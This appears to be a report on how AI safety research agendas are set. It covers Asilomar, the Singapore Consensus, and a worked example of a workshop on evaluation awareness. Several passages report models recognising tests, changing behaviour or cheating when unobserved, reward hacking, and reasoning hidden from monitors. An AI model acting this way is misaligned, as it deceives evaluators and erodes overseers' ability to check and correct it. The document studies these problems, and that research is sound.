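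Blue and Hogan get some facts wrong. They write that more than 1,000 people attended, but the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists 149 names, Conn's photograph caption adds a few others, and IIIM, an Icelandic institute whose director took part, puts the number at 150. Blue and Hogan may have confused participants with the thousands of people who later signed the principles. The mistake weakens their case, because a closed meeting of 150 is more exclusive than one of 1,000.

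Blue and Hogan also name six critics of the AI industry as "conspicuously absent", including Meredith Whittaker. But Whittaker, who then worked at Google, is on the list and in the photograph. The other five are not on the list. Kate Crawford, another prominent critic, spoke on the law panel, and the leaders of the American Civil Liberties Union and of Human Rights Watch's arms division spoke on the policy panel. The Distributed AI Research Institute, one of the organisations that Blue and Hogan call absent, didn't exist until 2021.

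The programme doesn't fit their description very well either. Two of the four themed sessions were about human-level AI and superintelligence, and the other two were about the economy and the law. Blue and Hogan say the sessions dealt partly with ways to circumvent regulation, but the session title they quote is about updating legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI.

Their claim about industry is better supported. Ten of the 149 people on the list worked for DeepMind and eight for other parts of Google or its parent company. Seven more worked for OpenAI or helped run it. Together, these two groups of developers made up one in six of the people listed, and others came from Facebook, IBM, Apple, Amazon and Baidu. Another 15 came from the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, all of which took a strong interest in the long-term future. Members of the public had no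 way to take part before the vote.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has defended the format, saying in its *Asilomar AI Principles* that meetings of experts from industry, academia and different countries can improve common understanding. FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo that the institute hoped to involve very diverse people but also wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of the developers "who really understand what systems are being developed".

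That is a good reason to invite developers, but not to let them vote without outsiders on how they should behave. FLI surveyed its guests online before the meeting, and it could have cheaply sent the same draft to trade unions, consumer groups and the five absent critics.

### The 2015 list eleven years later

The closest successor to the Puerto Rico list is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2025). It came from a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people met to agree on priorities for technical safety research. It groups the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. A second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which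 added societal resilience as a fourth area.

| Heading in 2015 | What it covered then | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mathematical proof that a system meets formal requirements | Any argument or guarantee that a system meets its specification |
| Validity | Badly chosen requirements, learning people's values | Specification and validation, including chatbots that reinforce harmful beliefs |
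| Security | Software flaws, cyberattacks, "containers" for untrusted AI | Hidden instructions that hijack AI agents, safeguards that users can't strip out |
| Control | Human control of vehicles and weapons, systems that accept shutdown | Monitoring and interrupting agents, checking AI that supervises other AI |
| Economics, law and ethics | Jobs, liability, privacy, autonomous weapons | Outside the scope, apart from some technical work on harms to users |
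| None | | Risk assessment |
| None | | Societal resilience |

The technical headings have changed little since 2015. Casper and Mindermann's glossary explains verification and validation with the same two questions that Russell and colleagues used. But verification now requires much less. In 2015, it meant giving high confidence that a system satisfied formal constraints, ideally through proof. By 2026, "qualitative or quantitative justifications" were enough. The most capable systems are huge neural networks that their developers only partly understand, and nobody can prove much about how such a system will behave in the world.

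Self-driving cars were a standard example in 2015, but Casper and Mindermann exclude them as too narrow. They also exclude research on AI policy, and with it most of the old list's questions about law and the economy. Those questions remain open, but this meeting was more specialised, so an economist would have to look elsewhere for an agenda.

Risk assessment is the biggest addition. Russell and colleagues wrote briefly about test-beds but did not give testing its own heading, and now it comes first. One reason is that developers can no longer infer a system's abilities from its design, so they have to train it and then find out what it can do. Another is that governments and companies have made release decisions depend on test results, so they need good tests.

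Several of the most urgent problems of 2026 don't appear in the 2015 list. Casper and Mindermann describe chatbots involved in suicides, a large increase in AI-made sexual images of real people, and powerful models that anyone can download and modify, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. The list also omits AI helping people make biological weapons. Russell and colleagues mostly imagined a developer losing control of a system, and paid much less attention to millions of ordinary users whose systems do what they ask.

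They were better at predicting cyberattacks. They thought attackers would probably use AI, and mentioned analysing code to find weaknesses. Eleven years later, according to Casper and Mindermann, new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

Some models now seem to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good results harder to trust. Bostrom, a participant, had foreseen this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. Russell and colleagues cite the book several times, but their list does not include the problem. It had no heading for testing, where the problem would naturally have fit.

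The four headings may have survived for reasons other than being the right way to divide up the subject. Verification and validation are ordinary terms in systems engineering, so two groups could easily have chosen them independently. But the groups weren't independent, because Russell and Tegmark sat on the steering committee for the 2026 report and FLI employees helped coordinate the writing. As with climate sensitivity, people who already know the old answer are likely to start from it.

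### Who goes to Singapore

The 2025 meeting drew on experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and the 2026 meeting drew on people from 13. Casper and Mindermann name about 120 contributors, including the steering committee and staff. More than a quarter of them worked for organisations in Singapore, including ten from the government agency that hosted the meeting.

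The biggest difference from 2017 is in Chinese participation. Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of Baidu, was the only person on FLI's list from a Chinese organisation. In 2026, roughly 20 contributors were from Chinese organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Ant Group, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Of the 14 steering committee members, five were based in China, four in the United States, three in Singapore and two in Canada.

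The leading American developers had far fewer contributors, with two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The contributors included officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office and India's technology ministry, but none from the United States government. So the people with the most direct knowledge of the strongest systems, and the government with the most power over those systems, had little part in agreeing on the priorities.

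As in 2015, much of the text was written before the meeting. The writers assembled a draft from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 29 governments, and from other lists of priorities. They then sent it to the committee and all the participants, and revised it several times. This makes good use of a two-day meeting, but it limits how much of the result can be credited to the meeting. Comparing the first draft with the final one would show which priorities the participants added, moved or removed.

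The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a smaller series with a more political purpose. Since 2023, they have brought together senior scientists from China and Western countries, first at an English country house and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Most of the scientists come from universities and research institutes rather than companies. In Beijing in 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Researchers can work on how to detect violations, but the agreement doesn't include a list of research priorities like Singapore's.

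The two series also overlap in leadership, since the four scientists who convened the first dialogue (Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Russell) all sat on Singapore's steering committee in 2026. Agreement between the two sets of statements is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it looks. It does show that a few respected people can keep Chinese and Western researchers talking for years, which may matter more than either set of statements.

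### Agendas that came from somewhere else

In June 2016, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (Krakovna, 2016) summarises the paper's five problems. A system may cause harmful side effects while doing its job. It may find a loophole that earns a high score without doing what its designer wanted (reward hacking). People may be unable to check enough of its work (scalable oversight). It may do something irreversible while exploring. It may also fail when conditions differ from those in its training.

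Nearly all of this fits under the 2015 headings of validity and control. The vacuum cleaner that dumps out its own dirt is a clear case of reward hacking. But the new paper described the problems in terms of the learning systems its authors were then building. A graduate student could read it, choose a problem and run an experiment, whereas much of the earlier list required new theory or training in a different profession.

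The paper was probably the more useful of the two agendas for technical research. The Puerto Rico meeting still contributed to it, since two of the paper's six authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended and received FLI grants. Christiano's grant was for research on oversight, though Steinhardt's was for a summer school. The authors who worked at companies could also start on their own problems without asking an outside funder, an advantage that a workshop's list does not provide.

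Funders can set an agenda more directly by funding only research on the questions they choose. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million and grants of up to £1 million each. It published a research agenda that divided alignment into problems for specialists in fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Like FLI's competition, this approach can attract people who would never have been invited to a safety workshop. The disadvantage is that applicants learn to describe their existing work in the funder's terms.

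Workshops and funders also overlap. By 2017, Dewey, one of the three people who had drafted the Puerto Rico list, was in charge of Open Philanthropy's support for technical safety research. He could then help decide which researchers got funding, and he would have brought his views about priorities to the job even if nobody reread the list. His appointment may have been one of the most important effects of the 2015 meeting, though he might have got the job without it.

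Companies can move faster than either. Several have written their own rules requiring tests for dangerous abilities before they release a model, which creates steady demand for research on such tests. Companies can also commit far more resources. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a four-year programme on aligning superintelligent systems. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had both been at Asilomar in 2017, led the programme. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both had resigned, and Leike went on to study the same questions at Anthropic.

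## Planning and judging an alignment workshop: a worked example

In this invented example, three researchers want to hold a workshop for 30 people from 9 to 11 March 2027 on how to test AI models that suspect they are being tested. This is a real problem. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will treat real users.

### Is the question ready?

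Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was in an evaluation. The institute published its findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it also does so in 90% of real conversations, it is suspicious in general and barely distinguishes tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for 12 older models in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, where guessing would give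 50%.

Recognising a test is also different from mentioning it or acting on it. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article by the think tank IAPS. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that suspicion of a test seemed to affect a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company doesn't say in which direction those choices changed, or by how much.

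The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a correct description of the purpose had the opposite effect to an incorrect one.

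A week later, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), reported an apparently contradictory result in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. After peralice added one line about testing to a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. But the line said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which hints at its purpose, so both results could mean that models respond to what they think a test is for. Another possible explanation is that the two companies' models differ, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

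This seems a good stage for a workshop. The best evidence on how models behave with real users belongs to companies, whose staff may be willing to discuss it at a workshop before they can publish it. If the disagreement were only about published results, the organisers could write a review article for much less money. If they can already write the recommendations themselves, they should cancel the workshop and publish a paper.

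### Writing the scope note

The organisers start with a one-page scope note, which gives participants the task of choosing the ten studies that would best show whether a test result still holds when the model suspects it is being tested. A broader question, such as whether anyone can trust safety tests, would cover more of what the public cares about but would be too much to answer in three days. Participants could easily finish a narrower one, such as how to word the prompts in coding tests, but the answer would probably be out of date by the summer.

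The note also defines four terms: suspecting a test, correctly recognising one, mentioning it, and changing behaviour because of it. Without these definitions, a participant quoting the 96% and another quoting the 2.3% could argue at length before noticing that they meant different things.

Then the organisers list the questions they are leaving out and, for each one, name a person or group who has agreed to take it up. They do this because the organisers at Asilomar excluded biological weapons without handing the subject to anyone.

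| Excluded question | Why the organisers leave it out | Who has agreed to take it up |
|---|---|---|
| How to catch misbehaviour when a model is in use | It is a large subject with its own specialists | A government monitoring team, which will report in June |
| How training makes models suspicious | It requires confidential training records | Two developers, who will publish a joint note by September |
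| Whether regulators should accept a test that the model recognised | It needs lawyers, officials and the public | A consumer group, which will hold an open meeting in May |
| Whether testers may deceive a model | It is an ethical question that experiments can't settle | Nobody yet |

Finding these people takes weeks of emails, and some will refuse. A short list of exclusions without names would be quicker, but readers couldn't tell whether someone else had taken on a question or it had been dropped. Writing "nobody yet" is embarrassing but useful, because a funder might notice it.

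If participants keep returning to an excluded question, the organisers have probably set the wrong scope. They plan to check the small groups' notes on the first evening. If a third of the groups have raised the same excluded question, the organisers will give it an hour on the second day.

### Getting the funder's promise first

Before inviting applications, the organisers ask a funder for a written commitment. They might approach the Alignment Project, a research programme listed in the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In this example, a funder promises £900,000 for at least three of the ten studies, awarded through a competition also open to people who missed the workshop. The funder will reply in writing about the other studies within 90 days.

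The organisers could instead hold the meeting first and look for money afterwards. Participants would then be freer to choose studies that no particular funder likes. But the NIH panels had that freedom, and nobody was obliged to respond to their recommendations.

A promise of money creates a conflict of interest, because participants may give high scores to studies they hope to run. Excluding everyone who might apply would remove most of the people who know how to do the research. The organisers therefore ask participants to declare which studies they might apply for, and calculate each study's score with and without its likely applicants. If a study falls out of the top ten without their scores, the organisers will note this in the report.

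Some of the studies will also need access that money can't buy. Outsiders can run Li and colleagues' benchmark on any model that accepts their queries, but they can't compare how a model behaves in tests and in real use unless a developer shares records of that use. Other methods require access to a model's internal workings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The organisers need at least one developer to promise such access in writing.

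The funder also seals a list of the studies it already expects to support. If the funder sees how people have scored the questions and then asks the organisers to add another, the organisers should publish the request. They should worry more if every study the funder pays for was on the sealed list.

### Drawing thirty names from sixty

The call for applications is open to anyone who has designed or run tests of AI models, or has studied a similar problem in another field. For example, an engineer who investigated cars with software that recognised emissions tests would qualify. Two people who aren't organisers check each application against these criteria without ranking the applicants. Suppose 60 people qualify for the 30 places.

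Organisers usually pick the 30 people they think are best. This brings in the strongest researchers and lets the organisers balance the group, but they will tend to pick people they know. It also ruins any later comparison with the people they didn't pick, since those they chose would probably have done more of this research anyway.

A lottery makes the two halves alike on average, including in ways that nobody can measure, so the 30 who miss out can serve as a comparison group at almost no cost. The lottery doesn't help people who never applied, so the organisers still need to advertise widely and pay for travel, as with the other remedies for exclusion.

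The main drawback is that chance can produce an unbalanced group. If six of the 60 come from other fields, there is about a one in ten chance that a single draw gives a place to at most one of them. The organisers can prevent this by drawing separately from three groups.

| Group | Eligible applicants | Places |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 24 | 12 |
| Universities, non-profits and governments | 30 | 15 |
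| Other fields | 6 | 3 |

If the draw excludes someone with essential data, that person can present by video but can't vote, and the organisers leave them out of later comparisons.

A lottery only works if the organisers accept the result. When someone drops out, the place should go to the next name drawn from the same group, even if a more famous person is available. The evaluation should compare people by whether they won a place, not whether they attended, because those who drop out may differ from those who come. If seven or eight winners drop out, the comparison becomes much weaker, and the organisers should find out why.

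### Ranking the questions: the Delphi method

The organisers collect questions from all 60 eligible applicants, merge the duplicates and remove the names. Suppose that leaves 40 questions. To rank them, the organisers use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each person scores the questions privately. A coordinator then sends everyone the median and spread of the scores for each question, along with the anonymous reasons people gave. Everyone scores again, and the coordinator repeats the process until the answers settle or people tire of it.

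The method is meant to let people learn from each other without knowing who said what, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague. It also works with more people than a workshop can hold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it with 272 experts.

Delphi reliably brings people's answers closer together. In an early RAND study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest at first and only about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody has found out whether the estimates were right.

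Some evidence suggests that the answers also become more accurate. In the experiments Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in 1999, Delphi groups did better than the average of people's separate judgements in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. But Fred Woudenberg had concluded in a 1991 review that Delphi was no more accurate than other methods, and that its agreement came largely from pressure to conform.

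Even the favourable studies are of limited help here. Many of the participants were students, and most of the studies asked for facts or forecasts that researchers could check, whereas nobody can check a ranking of 40 research questions against a correct answer. The better reasons to use Delphi for this workshop are that it protects people with unpopular views and records what everyone thought before they met.

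At the 2025 Singapore meeting, participants commented on a planning committee's draft instead, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. That is quicker and produces a more coherent document. But participants start from the committee's list, so it is hard to know what they would have proposed themselves.

To score the questions, the organisers can borrow from *Expert Survey* (2025), which had experts rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability, meaning how much progress is possible. It ranked the areas by multiplying the two ratings. Multiplying gives the same score of 27 to a vital but difficult question (9 × 3) and a trivial but easy one (3 × 9), so the organisers of this workshop rank by importance and publish tractability next to it.

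To test whether the meeting changed people's minds, all 60 people score the questions twice before the draw and once more two weeks after the workshop, before anyone outside has seen the report. Suppose participants' average score for a study of stated test purposes rises from 5.1 to 6.8, while the average among people who stayed at home rises from 5.0 to 6.5. Participants' scores rose by 1.7 points and the others' by 1.5, so the workshop seems to have added only about 0.2. The rest may well come from a paper that everyone read in February.

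Anyone who changes a score by more than two points gives a one-sentence reason. If most of the reasons amount to "I moved towards the median", the agreement isn't worth much. The organisers should also look at the full spread of scores, because a question that half the group scores 9 and the other half scores 1 has the same average as a question that everyone scores 5.

### Three days and a record of dissent

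On the first morning, people who have produced conflicting results present them. In the afternoon, participants split into groups of five. Each group takes a few of the highest-ranked questions and writes down what result would change its members' minds.

On the second day, the group turns questions into studies. To study test awareness, it could recommend giving models from five companies the same 200 tasks under four conditions: no mention of a test, a bare statement that it is a test, a correct statement of its purpose, and an incorrect one. Researchers would then compare the results with those from similar tasks in real use. This is a better recommendation than "more research on test awareness", which would cover almost anything. The group also writes down what would count as an answer, such as an effect in the same direction in at least four of the five companies' models.

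Everyone receives the full draft by six o'clock that evening. On the third morning, participants spend an hour silently reading it and writing comments. The organisers revise the text, and then everyone votes by secret ballot on the exact wording of each recommendation. At Asilomar, a show of hands on the general idea meant that people approved a document they hadn't seen in its final form, although voting that way here would take only five minutes and leave more time for discussion.

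Participants who disagree with the recommendation can write up to 300 words, which the organisers print directly below it. They don't have to sign their dissent, but they must say what evidence would change their minds.

Participants will have plenty to disagree about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. A participant who finds this convincing might think the workshop is about a minor problem. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Someone who agrees with that decision might think that better prompts can't fix this kind of test.

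If the organisers published only the vote totals, a funder would see that 22 people voted for a study and eight against, but wouldn't learn what the eight thought was wrong with it. The totals alone would, however, be shorter and harder to quote out of context.

An empty dissent section is a bad sign if the private scores were spread out. When eight people score a study near the bottom and none of them writes a dissent, they may be afraid to, or may just be in a hurry to leave. The organisers should email everyone a week later and ask again for dissents.

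### How soon the agenda should expire

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. If AI systems are doing much more of the work of building their successors, a list of questions about today's models could go out of date quickly.

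The 26% doesn't directly show how long an agenda will stay useful, because it measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve. A closer measure came two months later, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If an agenda used to stay useful for two years, it might now last one. That is only a rough guide, and outsiders can't check much of the assessment behind it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

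Claims about particular models can become outdated much sooner. peralice wrote that models often don't stop cheating even when it's obvious they're being tested, but four days later that was no longer true of the newest model.

The organisers decide that the list will expire after one year, with a check after six months. Three months would keep it current, but the funder would only just have replied by then. Two years would give researchers time to finish, but developers would probably have replaced every model that participants had in mind. Any statement about a named model expires when its developer replaces that model. Existing grants run to completion, but nobody should award new funding based on the list after 11 March 2028.

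For the six-month check, all 60 people score the questions again online, which should take about an hour each. Someone from outside the workshop also checks whether the framing is outdated, starting with the assumptions in the scope note. One of these, that testers can learn what a model suspects by reading the reasoning it writes down, may no longer hold. According to 凤凰网, the UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down could probably also suspect it is being tested without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

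In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. If specialists who track the subject full-time are surprised after seven months, a workshop's organisers should expect to be surprised too. If the six-month scores come back almost unchanged, the organisers should suspect that people copied their old answers.

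### Why one workshop can't show a rise in joint work

After the workshop, the organisers will want to know whether it worked. Counting new partnerships is tempting, because joint applications are easy to find. In the Harvard experiment, 0.16% of pairs in different rooms applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28% of pairs who shared a room. Suppose this workshop has an equally large effect. The number of pairs needed in each group to detect it is

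n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.0016 and p₂ is 0.0028. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. This gives 7.84 × 0.00439 ÷ 0.00000144, or about 24,000 pairs in each group.

Thirty people form 435 pairs, so the organisers would need about 55 workshops and 55 comparison groups of unsuccessful applicants. At four workshops a year, that would take almost 14 years. Even *Engineering serendipity*, which followed the Harvard scientists for six years, had only 15,817 pairs in total.

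The true number of workshops is higher still, because the formula treats every pair as independent. Each participant belongs to 29 pairs, so a very sociable person can produce several joint applications, while a bad-tempered meeting can prevent any. If the outcomes of any two pairs at the same workshop have a correlation of 0.001, the number of workshops rises from 55 to about 79, and at a correlation of 0.005 it rises to about 174.

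We can therefore learn almost nothing from a single workshop's count of joint applications. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 30% chance of getting none, compared with 50% at the lower rate. An organiser shouldn't conclude that a workshop failed because it led to no joint applications, or take three as strong evidence that it succeeded.

A funder that pays for many workshops could better judge their effects by pairing similar topics and tossing a coin to decide which topic in each pair gets a meeting. *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar design at the University of Florida. The team matched research communities that had similar interests and productivity but no joint projects, then randomly chose one from each pair. In the chosen community, they offered two researchers who hadn't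 recently worked together a financial incentive to do so.

### Tests that suit a single workshop

Because a lottery decides who attends, an evaluator can fairly compare the 30 participants with the 30 unsuccessful applicants. Eighteen months after the workshop, the evaluator can count how many people in each group have started work on one of the ten chosen studies. With groups this small, the test can reliably detect only a large difference. If 20% of the unsuccessful applicants have started such work, about 53% of the participants would need to have done so for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pooling the results of five similar workshops would lower that figure to about 34%. The comparison also misses anything that unsuccessful applicants learn by reading the published agenda.

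The evaluator can learn more by tracing each recommendation. For each chosen study, they look for a grant or company project on the same question, then check when the work began, whether the funder's call used the workshop's wording, and whether the researchers had already proposed something similar. They also check the funder's sealed list.

The evaluator then runs the same search on the ten questions that narrowly missed the list. Suppose it finds new funded projects on six of the ten chosen questions and three of the ten rejected ones. This is only weak evidence that the choice mattered, because if it had made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of the chosen questions would still occur about 18% of the time.

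Suppose the funder that promised to follow the agenda paid for three of the six projects on chosen questions, and one of those three was on its sealed list. Other funders paid for the remaining three, and for all three projects on rejected questions. So there is no sign that the agenda influenced anyone except the funder that made the promise. That funder supported two studies it had not planned to, so it is fair to conclude that the workshop redirected two grants. This is a much smaller claim than "research took off on six of our ten priorities".

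Two redirected grants could still justify the cost if the studies are good, which someone has to judge by reading them, preferably someone who didn't attend. The chosen questions also scored higher to begin with, and might have attracted more money even without a workshop. Comparing the questions ranked sixth to tenth with those ranked eleventh to fifteenth reduces this problem, but leaves only five questions in each group.

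### Reading someone else's agenda

Most readers will not have taken part in the workshop and will see only the finished document. They can usually make the checks below in an hour or two. An agenda that does badly on them may still contain good questions.

- How did the organisers choose the participants, and how many people did they turn away?
- Which questions did they exclude, and has anyone agreed to take those up?
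- How much of the text existed before the meeting? If there is an early draft, compare it with the final version.
- Did participants vote privately, and had they seen the exact wording?
- Does the document include any disagreement? If 30 experts agreed on everything, look for vague recommendations.
- Who promised to act on the results, and could the people who ranked the questions receive the money?
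- Could you search a list of grants and tell whether someone is already doing each study?
- When does the agenda expire, and have developers replaced the models it discusses?
- If the organisers say it succeeded, what happened to the questions they almost chose?
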